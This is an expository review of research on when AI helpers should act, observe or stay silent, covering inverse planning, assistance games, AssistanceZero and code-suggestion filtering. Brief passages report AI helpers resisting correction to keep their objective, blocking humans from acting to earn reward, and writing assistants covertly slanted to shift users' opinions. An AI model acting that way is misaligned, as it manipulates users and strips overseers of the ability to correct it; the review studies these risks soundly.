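People often say something vague and rely on their actions to make it clear. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a helper called CLIPS that uses both the words and the actions. It assumes that the person has a joint plan with the helper in mind, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions part of what the helper should do. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out such plans and scores the person's actions with the exponential formula. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to use those words if they had that plan. The team gave CLIPS a range of possible values for β instead of fixing it.

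In one example, someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't give a number, but the helper can infer from the plates that it should fetch three of each.

If a helper treats both parties' actions as evidence of the shared plan, it may take its own inaction as a sign that the person's goal needs no help. The longer it waits, the more confident it becomes that it should keep waiting. CLIPS avoids this by treating only the person's actions and words as evidence of the goal.

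The team tested it on 30 problems in a puzzle game, where the person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems in a simulator. They also showed 100 people 15 puzzles each and asked them to judge the goal and the best way to help. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Puzzle game | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
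| Actions and instructions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human judges, with both | 0.67 | not tested |

In the puzzle game, a blind guess among four gems would score 0.25, so the actions alone revealed very little. The helper that relied only on actions needed plans 1.68 times as long as CLIPS's. GPT-4V, a multimodal language model from 2023, scored 0.29 with both kinds of evidence, though current models would presumably do better.

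The team wrote the problems to vary how much the actions and the words gave away, so the low score for actions doesn't mean that ordinary behavior is this uninformative. The results do show that a few actions can leave many goals possible and that one ambiguous sentence can then settle which is right. An unprompted instruction is also a next move, and it may be the one worth waiting for. CLIPS couldn't ask questions, and it had to list every possible goal and plan, which becomes impractical when there are many.

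### Learning from someone's desktop

A person at a computer has too many possible goals to list. Coco, a desktop assistant described in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), has a language model look at screenshots every few seconds and write down what the user is doing, what they are probably trying to achieve right now, and whether to offer help. It doesn't calculate explicit probabilities for goals or assume a value of β. Coco saves these notes in memory and retrieves the relevant ones for its next decision.

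Coco then learns from the user's reaction, counting its decision to make an offer as right if the user engages with it and wrong if the user rejects it. Learning from these reactions alone could teach Coco to offer less and less, because users can't reject an offer it never made. So Coco also looks back for times when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and treats those as missed chances. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are guesses about what the user wanted.

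To test this without recording private activity, the researchers took recordings of computer tasks, invented four users with different attitudes to help, and had a language model decide when each would have wanted it. Learning raised the F1 score from 0.12–0.19 to 0.35–0.48, depending on the model. The best-scoring version's false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.05 to 0.25, mostly because it had rarely offered help before learning. When that version output only its decision, without writing down the activity and the intent, its F1 score was 0.30 instead of 0.48. Writing down the intent may therefore help with timing, but the comparison also removed the description of the activity, and the researchers didn't check whether the inferred intents were correct.

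Ten people also used Coco for a week of ordinary work. An approximate F1 score, based on their ratings, dismissals and direct requests, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of the ten got no suggestion they found helpful. One of the researchers kept a record of what Coco learned on their own computer. By the second day, it had learned to offer help whenever a "TODO" was on the screen. By the fifth, it used the researcher's next action to decide, offering help if they were filling in the TODO and staying silent if they were scrolling through the document to check it.

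The study had only ten participants, and all of them used the version that learned, so some of the improvement could come from people getting used to Coco. The score also misses times when someone would have liked help but didn't ask. Much of what Coco learns comes from people's reactions to its offers, which are a different kind of evidence from what they do unprompted.

### When the helper moves first

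In the three-line example, a programmer who types `import sqlite3` unprompted makes the database version 93% likely. Now suppose the helper suggests that line. Perhaps 90% of programmers who want the database accept it, and so do 30% of those who want a file, because they are in a hurry or trust the helper. Acceptance then makes the database only 82% likely. A helper that treats an accepted line like a typed one will be too confident. (Acceptance as a training signal comes up again in "Deciding whether to show a code suggestion".)

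The helper can correct for this if it knows how readily people accept things they don't want. The problem is harder if the suggestion changes what they want. Most of the evidence on this comes from writing tasks, where there is rarely one right answer.

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, had 109 people write 1,308 captions for photographs on a phone keyboard. The keyboard always suggested three words for some captions, did so only when its confidence was high for others, and suggested nothing for the rest. The researchers counted a word as unpredictable if the keyboard would not have suggested it before the person typed its first letter, whether or not suggestions were on. Captions averaged 6.7 such words without suggestions and 5.5 with constant suggestions. Showing only high-confidence suggestions didn't solve the problem, because those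 captions averaged 5.8.

Arnold and his co-authors think the suggestions changed what people wrote in two ways. Sometimes people used a suggested word in place of their own, such as "man" instead of "hitter". At other times a suggestion led them to skip a word, as when someone about to write "green tennis court" sees "tennis" and leaves out "green". Laziness alone doesn't explain the results, because people wrote the longest captions when they had no suggestions and had to type every letter, even though they would have found shorter ones acceptable. In a related dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable.

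When a helper learns by watching people write, its own suggestions make their writing more predictable, so its predictions look more accurate. But the suggestions also displace some words that would have given the helper new information.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found changes in style as well as in single words. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favorite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half got suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they stopped typing for a tenth of a second. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Indian and American essays scored 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A classifier trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with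 them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Better grammar didn't explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

The evidence that people changed their topic is much weaker. The model always suggested pizza or sushi first, and three of the 36 Indians with suggestions wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 without. Christmas was always the first festival it suggested, but the share of Indians who wrote about it rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity the model suggested. People who knew what they wanted to write about seem to have mostly kept their topic but changed the details. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions often described worship and the festival's religious meaning, while those with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

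Writing suggestions can shift people's opinions too. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest got suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Another 500 people judged the sentences. Writers with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

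Some of this shift came from convenience. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted the posts of the quickest writers by 0.38, and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. But the writers' answers to a later survey shifted too. Of those who had used the favorable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. These survey shifts were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced.

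The assistant in that experiment requested a suggestion after the writer paused for three-quarters of a second. A pause that short may only mean the writer is deciding what to say, which is when a suggestion is most likely to replace their own thought.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* later found the same kind of effect on other topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. Suggestions changed people's attitudes more than the same arguments did as ordinary text, and warning people about the bias made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, attitudes shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who had accepted none of the suggestions. So a helper can't remove its influence from the evidence just by discounting the text that the user accepted, because suggestions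 the user ignored may still have changed what they typed by hand.

In both studies, the researchers slanted the assistants on purpose, so an ordinary helper would probably shift opinions less. But the model Agarwal and colleagues used favored Western examples without being instructed to.

### Did the suggestions mislead people or help them?

One reasonable objection to calling all this distortion is that people often don't know exactly what they want until they see some options. A programmer who sees a suggested `import sqlite3` might remember that the team moved its users to a database last month. If the helper had waited, the programmer would have realized this only after writing the wrong function.

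A suggestion can help even when the user rejects it. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a hypothetical writer who wants an engaging introduction to a book and keeps getting suggestions like "a revolutionary" and "a groundbreaking". The phrases are so empty that she realizes she has to decide what is engaging about the book. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) describes a user study of a tool that offered writers related pictures, sounds and text. The tool helped people who felt stuck and inspired what they wrote next, even if they didn't accept the suggested text.

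The experiments above either assigned suggestions at random or, in Arnold's study, had each person write with and without them, so the results show that suggestions change what people write. They don't show whether the writing improved. Arnold's participants liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose constant suggestions 206 times and no suggestions 20 times. They also left fewer typos with suggestions on. But people can like a keyboard without preferring the captions they write with it, and a caption that says "man" is less specific than one that says "hitter".

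The study of social media posts gives somewhat stronger evidence. It randomly assigned people an assistant, and the two groups moved in opposite directions, so they can't both have been uncovering a view they already held. Some people may have had no settled view and come across a good argument for one side, which is closer to learning than to being misled. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect, because the posts differed from the first sentence on and most people didn't think the assistant had influenced them. But the researchers couldn't identify the mechanism.

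To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to know what each person wanted before the suggestion appeared, and which version they preferred later, without the helper. Agarwal and colleagues say their design couldn't show what people would have written unaided. Studies of other tasks have recorded people's views before the AI could influence them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. For writing, *Borrowed or kept* describes an experiment in which one group had to submit a thesis and an outline before the AI became available.

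Asking people to commit themselves first could also change the result. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the writing task, in case people felt bound by their answers. Letting the user make the first move has the same drawback on a smaller scale, since someone who has typed `import csv` may keep using a file when a database would have been better. A helper that waits gets evidence it hasn't influenced, but it learns only what the person had in mind at that point. That is enough if they already know what they want. "What a helper gains by letting the human go first" deals with people who are still learning their own preferences, and "How current language models choose between speaking, asking and staying silent" covers users whose intent is still unformed.

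## What a helper gains by letting the human go first

The value of observing is the gain from waiting for one more human action instead of acting now. But most tasks take many actions, and the best plan may mix helping, watching and asking. Researchers study such plans with *assistance games*, in which a human and a helper share a goal that only the human knows at the start.

### When wrong guesses do no harm

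*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) analyzes an early version of this problem, called the hidden-goal model. A user and a helper take turns. Both can see the state of the task, but only the user knows the goal, which comes from a known list and doesn't change during the task. The helper knows how likely each goal is and how a user with that goal tends to act. It can also pass on its turn and let the user act.

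Fern and Tadepalli proved that finding the helper's best policy in this model is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case. But their proof relies on unusual tasks in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the end. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) expected ordinary users to reveal their goals in their first few actions, even if the helper does nothing. In that case, the helper can do well without planning how to gather information.

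A simpler version, the helper-action model, makes the helper's task much easier. Before each of the user's actions, the helper prepares one action the user might take, such as opening a door or offering a shortcut to a folder. If the user takes that action, they save some effort. The model assumes that users can do the task well alone, that they accept help exactly when it serves their goal, and that unhelpful suggestions do them no harm. A helper that knew the goal would have every suggestion accepted, so the regret is the number of suggestions the user doesn't accept.

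Fern and Tadepalli studied a simple policy in which the helper keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done so far, and always suggests the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. They showed that the policy's expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior, in bits. If the user could be looking for any of 1,000 equally likely folders, the entropy is just under 10 bits, so the helper will make fewer than 10 wrong suggestions on average, however many clicks the search takes.

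The proof shows that each wrong suggestion at least halves the total prior probability of the goals still on the list. The helper always suggests the action that suits the largest share of that probability. If the share is at least half, the helper can rule out all of those goals after a wrong suggestion, because a user with any of them would have accepted. If the share is less than half, the action the user takes instead also suits less than half, and only goals that fit that action stay on the list. After *n* mistakes, the list holds at most 1/2ⁿ of the original probability. The true goal is still on it, so if that goal had a prior of 1/8, the helper can make at most three mistakes.

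This policy never waits, because the user acts after every suggestion anyway and a wrong suggestion does no harm. Waiting is therefore justified only if at least one of the model's assumptions is false. For example, a programmer who accepts an unwanted `import sqlite3` because they're in a hurry violates the second assumption. The helper would then permanently rule out the file version, even though the programmer wanted it.

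Waiting also reduces the damage from a somewhat inaccurate prior over the user's goals. Fern and colleagues proved that the inaccuracy adds to the bound on expected regret by at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the helper's prior is from the true one. A helper that knows nothing about the prior can treat all goals as equally likely and still make at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals.

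### When the human can teach

In the hidden-goal model, the user acts according to a fixed rule. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead treated the human as a second player who can plan around the helper. Their definition has these parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, depending on the current state and both actions
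- a set of possible goals, written θ, of which only the human sees the true one
- one reward function, which depends on θ and pays both players the same amount
- a prior over starting states and goals, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less

At each step, the human and the helper both act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The helper does better when it knows θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the helper has a reason to learn, even though neither is rewarded directly.

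In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind.

Suppose θ is 0.52. Paperclips are then slightly more valuable, so a person working alone would make two of them, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to act as though they were alone concludes that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The person does better by making one of each, worth 1, if the robot takes this to mean that the two are about equally valuable. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more. With these figures, one of each is the best first move whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

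A first move can reveal more when the user knows that the helper is watching. But the user and the helper have to interpret the move in the same way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their best pair of policies assumes perfect coordination beforehand. They also proved that, for such a pair, the helper can choose its actions using only the current state and its posterior over θ, without the full history of the task.

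### Doing the shared work first

A helper can do useful work while it waits for the user to reveal the goal. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere. The person could want apple, blueberry or cherry filling. Every pie needs dough, so the robot can make the dough now and leave the filling until it can find out which one the person wants.

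As an invented example, suppose making the dough takes 10 minutes, adding the filling takes 5, baking takes 40, and the person will be available in 15 minutes. If the robot does nothing until then, the pie is ready after 70 minutes. If it makes the dough and then waits, the pie is ready after 60. If it makes the dough and guesses the filling, the pie is ready after 55 minutes when the guess is right, and after 70 when it is wrong and the robot has to start again. With three equally likely fillings, guessing takes 65 minutes on average. Guessing is the fastest plan on average only when one filling is more than two-thirds likely.

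A system that learned the goal in one stage and acted in the next couldn't find the 60-minute plan. To find it, the robot has to account for two things while it is still uncertain about the goal: it will learn more later, and dough will be useful whatever it learns. The same reasoning applies to the documentation line in `load_users`.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied helpers that must act before they know the goal and then learn it all at once. One of their examples is a driver waiting for the next customer, who is equally likely to be at the airport or in the center, 30 minutes away. A driver who parks at either place is 2 minutes from one group of customers and 30 from the other, or 16 on average. A driver who parks halfway is always 15 minutes away, so halfway is the best place to wait even though it isn't the best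 place for either group.

Turner and colleagues proved that the best policy before the goal arrives balances immediate reward against the ability to serve many goals later. If the helper has the same probability p of learning the goal at every step, it should value each state like this:

```
(1 − p) × average reward in this state, over all possible goals
    + p × average future reward from this state if the helper
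          learns the goal now and then acts perfectly
```

The helper should also discount later steps more steeply when p is high, since it will probably know the goal by then. If it never learns the goal, the best it can do is maximize average reward, but if it learns the goal immediately, it never uses the policy for acting without that knowledge.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea on two small grid tasks with an existing cautious method, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of random goals. They scored the agents as if they learned their true goal after 10 of 20 steps. In a task where the agent could shove a crate irreversibly into a corner, the cautious agent beat an ordinary one on 78% of 1,000 random goals. In another task, where the agent could bump into a pacing person, the cautious agent beat the ordinary one on only 49%. Turner and colleagues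 couldn't explain the difference. Caution probably helped more in the first task because a crate in a corner stays there.

A helper that keeps its own options open isn't always safe. Turner and colleagues warn that it might prevent people from correcting it, so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. (Keeping the *user's* options open is a different aim, covered in "Training a model to stop where the user has to decide".)

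### When people don't yet know what they want

In all these models, the human knows the goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. In the assistive version, the human suggests an option, the helper chooses that option or a different one, and the human sees the payoff. The helper sees the suggestions but not the payoffs.

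If the human already knows which option is best but sometimes slips, the helper can use whichever option they have suggested most often. As long as the human suggests the best option more often than any other, the helper's total expected regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the task goes on. With two options and a human who suggests the better one 80% of the time, the formula gives at most five uses of the worse option on average. At 60%, the limit rises to about 49. In the ordinary bandit problem, no method can keep regret below a fixed limit, because a player who doesn't know the payoffs has to keep checking the alternatives.

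The same helper can fail badly with someone who is still learning, because a learner's mistake, unlike a random slip, can make the next mistake more likely. A programmer trying out two charting libraries might, by chance, see the better one crash the first time and suggest the other from then on. The helper counts the suggestions, concludes that the programmer prefers the worse library and always uses it, so the programmer never gets any evidence that would change their mind. Chan and colleagues proved that a helper and a learner can keep each other on a worse option forever.

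A helper can still assist a learner who most often suggests the option with the best results so far. It can usually follow the learner's most common suggestion but occasionally try each option, doing so less often over time. The learner then gets enough experience of each option, and the share of bad choices falls toward zero.

The researchers also trained helpers in simulation, with four options and 50 rounds. One simulated learner usually chose the option with the best results so far and occasionally picked at random. A helper trained for this learner raised the learner's total reward by 2.13 compared with no help, but a helper trained on the assumption that the human already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95.

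Another simulated human stuck with an option after a success and switched at random after a failure. This strategy does poorly without help, but it lets the helper infer how the last round went. With help, the human's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Regret with help was generally lower when a human's early choices revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

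In that setup, the helper sees a suggestion every round without giving anything up. Chan and colleagues also tested a *preemptive* mode, in which the helper moves first and either picks an option itself or lets the human pick, so it sees the human's choice only if it gives up its own turn. The trained helper went through three phases. It first tried the options about equally often, so that the human could see what each was like. Then it yielded for several rounds and watched what the human chose. In the last rounds, it picked the option it judged best. A helper trained for a human who already knew the best option skipped the first phase.

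This qualifies the advice to watch first when the goal is unclear. Someone who hasn't tried the options can't reveal much by choosing among them. If a person has never designed a dashboard, the helper might make several different layouts, let them choose and adjust for a while, and only then take over.

But the model leaves out the risk, described in "Reading intent from what the user does", that a real person may come to prefer a layout because the helper showed it first. The model's payoffs are fixed, so the helper's choices can change what the human knows but not what they like. The humans were also simulated with simple strategies, and the helper's actions affected later rounds only through what the human learned. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a later retrospective, describes the setup as probably the simplest assistance game with a human who is still learning.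 The setup shows why a good plan can start with the helper's own moves, but not how many examples a person needs.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers could previously solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, usually with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Both players gain one point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

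Some parts of the task require the assistant to know more about the player's plan than others. Almost every house needs a foundation, so the assistant can help with one early, but the final decorations depend on the particular plan. The trained assistant watched players dig the outline of a foundation, then dug out the inside. It also learned from corrections. After it built walls one block too tall, the player broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant removed the rest.

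PPO, a widely used method for training a policy by trial and error, failed at this task. The reward was very noisy because it also depended on what the human did, and because a sensible guess about the plan could still be wrong. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. An assistant that holds back may therefore have learned only that its mistakes are penalized, without learning what it could gain by watching the human.

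Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which made it slightly more active. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero, which adapts the chess and Go program AlphaZero, separates prediction from choice. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses those predictions to simulate what would happen after each move the assistant could make. A simulated human working alone completed 71% of a house with 200 actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80%, and the human needed 158 actions. With the best PPO assistant, the pair completed only 74%, and the human needed 191.

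The team then used a more realistic simulated human to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in more familiar ways. The first predicts the human's next action and takes that action only when it is very confident, much as a code completion tool does. The second starts from the first and learns to imitate a human expert helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
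|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Acts when confident | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The confident predictor did so little because it never planned ahead. Its predictions of the human's exact next action rarely reached high confidence, but there was still plenty of useful work to do. Requiring high confidence about the next action is therefore not a good substitute for working out which actions would help. The comparison is less fair to the expert-imitating assistant, which learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert and might have done considerably better with more.

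*AssistanceZero* also reports a study with sixteen people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the expert-imitating assistant, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of blocks they had to place and break. The study is small, but it shows that a policy trained with simulated people can help real people.

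### How fast a pair can learn to cooperate

In the Minecraft game, the assistant trained on thousands of houses before it worked with a human. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues asked how well a human and an assistant can do if they have to learn to cooperate as they go. In each round, the human sees their current preference, which may change between rounds, and acts first. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward.

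The researchers compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Finding that pair is too hard, so they aim for 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of its reward. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Over T rounds, their learning methods fall short of the 63% target by a total that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the two parties start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, which is essentially the best possible rate.

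In both cases, the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero, but this can be very slow. The first bound also includes a factor that grows with the number of actions. If each party has 10 actions, that factor is 100, and unless the formula's unstated constant is tiny, the guarantee means little until after 100 million rounds, more than anyone will have with an assistant. The shared code reduces the number of rounds needed to tens of thousands, ignoring the formula's logarithms.

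The method works because the human rarely changes how they signal their preferences, while the assistant adapts quickly to each change. This suggests that a user who sticks to a few habits should be easier to assist, even if those habits aren't ideal. But the proof also requires the human to follow a particular learning algorithm, which real users won't do. Since the human acts first in every round, the results don't show when an assistant should give up its turn.

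### Testing the assumptions

All these models assume that the true goal is among those the helper considers. If a programmer wants `load_users` to fetch its list from a web service, a helper that considers only files and databases will become increasingly confident in one of two wrong answers. Fern and colleagues' bound on extra regret becomes infinite when the prior gives the true goal zero probability, so it no longer guarantees anything. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar problem in a robot that follows orders. If its model leaves out something the person cares about, it can keep making bad choices however many orders it sees. A helper can reserve some probability for "something else" and ask when that becomes likely, which limits the damage but doesn't reveal the missing goal. The Minecraft assistant did well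 on houses it had never seen, but all its goals were houses, and it knew how the game would score them.

The helper also needs a reasonably accurate model of how people act. *AssistanceZero* compared eight simulated humans with recordings of real players. The simulated humans that only maximized reward, including one close to the exponential choice model, predicted real actions worst and built houses much faster than real players did. Assistants trained with them also performed worst. The most useful simulated humans combined imitation of real players with some planning, and they learned from only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

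A helper that expects people to teach can also go wrong by treating ordinary actions as deliberate signals, and it will probably make this mistake often. Hadfield-Menell showed that when a person uses their actions purely as signals, a helper that interprets them correctly can perform as well as possible, but one that misinterprets them can do arbitrarily badly. In the paperclip example, if a person made one of each item just for variety, the robot would make 50 of each, even if the person much preferred paperclips.

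The last assumption in the helper-action model is that the user acts every turn, whether or not they expect help. Real users may learn to wait for help instead. If an editor completes the function whenever the programmer pauses for a few seconds, some programmers will start pausing on purpose after the first line. They then never write the second line, which would have shown what they wanted. A pause also becomes harder to interpret, because it may mean "go ahead" instead of "I'm stuck".

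Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human as a player, which at least allows for this behavior. Stalling may even be efficient if both sides understand that a pause is a request for help. Otherwise, each can end up waiting for the other. The Minecraft study couldn't show whether people learn to hold back, because each participant built only one house with each assistant. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and check whether they do less before the helper steps in.

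## Deciding whether to show a code suggestion

In a code editor, the helper can act whenever the programmer stops typing. After a brief pause, a completion tool such as GitHub Copilot sends the nearby code to a language model and shows the model's continuation at the cursor as grey "ghost text". The programmer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to reject it, which makes the grey text disappear.

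In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft. In about 1,675 hours of coding, Copilot showed them 168,807 suggestions, or around 100 an hour, and they accepted 33,523, about one in five. Reading each of the others took a little time. An editor could save that time by waiting until the programmer asks for a suggestion with a keyboard shortcut, but the programmer would then have to know when the model is likely to be right, and stopping to ask could break their concentration. Mozannar and colleagues instead looked for a rule the editor could use to decide which suggestions to hold back.

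### When a suggestion saves time

The rule compares how long the programmer can expect to take with and without the suggestion. Let P be the probability that they accept it, V the time they need to read and verify it, and L any time they spend waiting for it to appear. If they accept, they spend time E editing the result. If they reject, they spend time W writing the code themselves. Assuming that a programmer who rejects a suggestion has as much left to write as one who never saw it, the two totals are:

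```
time if shown     = V + L + P × E + (1 − P) × W
time if not shown = W
```

They are equal when P × (W − E) = V + L, which gives the threshold probability:

```
P* = (V + L) / (W − E)
   = (verification time + latency)
     / (writing time after rejection − editing time after acceptance)
```

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to verify, the code takes 20 seconds to write by hand, and an accepted suggestion takes 8 seconds to edit. The threshold P* is then 3 / (20 − 8) = 0.25. Showing the suggestion cuts the expected time from 20 seconds to 17 if the programmer has a 50% chance of accepting it, but raises it to 21.8 seconds if the chance is 10%. This is Horvitz's threshold with time as the utility, because showing a suggestion wastes 3 seconds if it is unwanted and saves 9 if it is wanted, which gives 3 / (9 + 3) = 0.25.

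Latency only matters if the programmer is waiting for the suggestion rather than thinking. If they have paused on purpose and wait one second for the text, they lose that second, so the threshold rises to 0.33.

The possibility of better help later also raises the threshold. Mozannar and colleagues note that the writing and editing times should account for any help from later suggestions. If the programmer will probably get a good suggestion after typing another few words, the remaining writing might take 14 seconds instead of 20. P* then doubles to 3 / (14 − 8) = 0.5. In principle, the formula covers the value of waiting for the user's next action, but an editor would have to predict the later suggestions to use it.

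Even the simpler quantities are hard to predict. The team's best model for predicting verification time explained only 13% of the variation and did little better than guessing the median every time. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. They could predict acceptance much better, so their method hides a suggestion when its predicted probability of acceptance is too low, instead of trying to calculate the seconds saved.

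### Filtering in two stages

The method, conditional suggestion display from human feedback, can sometimes decide whether to show a suggestion before the language model has generated it. A first model estimates the probability of acceptance from the code and the recent history of the session. For example, if the programmer has rejected the last 30 suggestions, they will probably reject the next one too, whatever it contains. The first model decides alone only when the entropy of its prediction is low. A 3% chance of acceptance has an entropy of 0.19 bits, so the editor could skip the suggestion and save the computing time. A 40% chance is too uncertain, so the editor generates the suggestion and a second model uses the text to decide whether to show it.

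Seeing the text helps a lot. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the second model scored the accepted one higher about 80% of the time. A model that couldn't see the text did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The team set the thresholds so that programmers would have rejected nearly all the hidden suggestions, then tested the filter on held-out logs. The filter could hide 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. For 12.9% of all suggestions, it made the decision without generating any text. A more aggressive version that always generated the text first could hide 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

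Those percentages understate the errors, because programmers reject most suggestions anyway. Programmers in the test data accepted 22.5% of the suggestions they saw. The milder filter would have hidden about 6% of those accepted suggestions, and the aggressive one about 20%. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that the aggressive filter would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6%, which they expected to be an overestimate. Subtracting all the wrongly hidden suggestions from the accepted ones gives a rate of about 38%.

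The evaluation also replayed old logs, so no programmer had used the filtered version. GitHub has since built a minimal form of the method into Copilot.

The editor also lacks important evidence about what the programmer is thinking. In a separate study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions, choosing from twelve states. With these labels, predictions of whether a programmer would accept a suggestion were 83.6% accurate, up from 61.9%. An editor could not match this in practice because it has no such labels, and knowing what they did next may have influenced how the programmers labeled their sessions. But the result suggests that the same suggestion in the same code can be welcome at one moment and unwelcome at another. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*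 (2025) describes a deployed filter that relies only on the programmer's behavior, ignoring both the code and the model's confidence.

### What happens after the editor stays silent

Filters of this kind have since run in real products. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes two models tested at JetBrains, which makes programming editors. Only about 31% of the suggestions its servers generated reached the screen, and programmers accepted about 31% of those, so roughly nine in ten went unused. One model, the trigger, decided whether to request a suggestion, and the other, the filter, decided whether to show it.

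The filter raised acceptance rates by 46.5% in Java, 32.9% in Python and 47.6% in Kotlin, compared with the rates of programmers randomly assigned to go without it. But the share of code that came from completions was 10% to 14% lower with the filter. With only 62 to 151 people in each group, these drops were not statistically significant, though they match what the team saw when testing on logs. The filter was probably hiding some suggestions that people would have used.

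The trigger test was much larger, with about 3,500 Kotlin programmers who all had the filter. The trigger blocked around 20% of requests, but suggestions generated per person fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think the programmers changed how they worked, which created more opportunities for completions. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing and soon pauses again, so withholding one often only postpones the decision. Acceptance rose by 2.7%, and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%.

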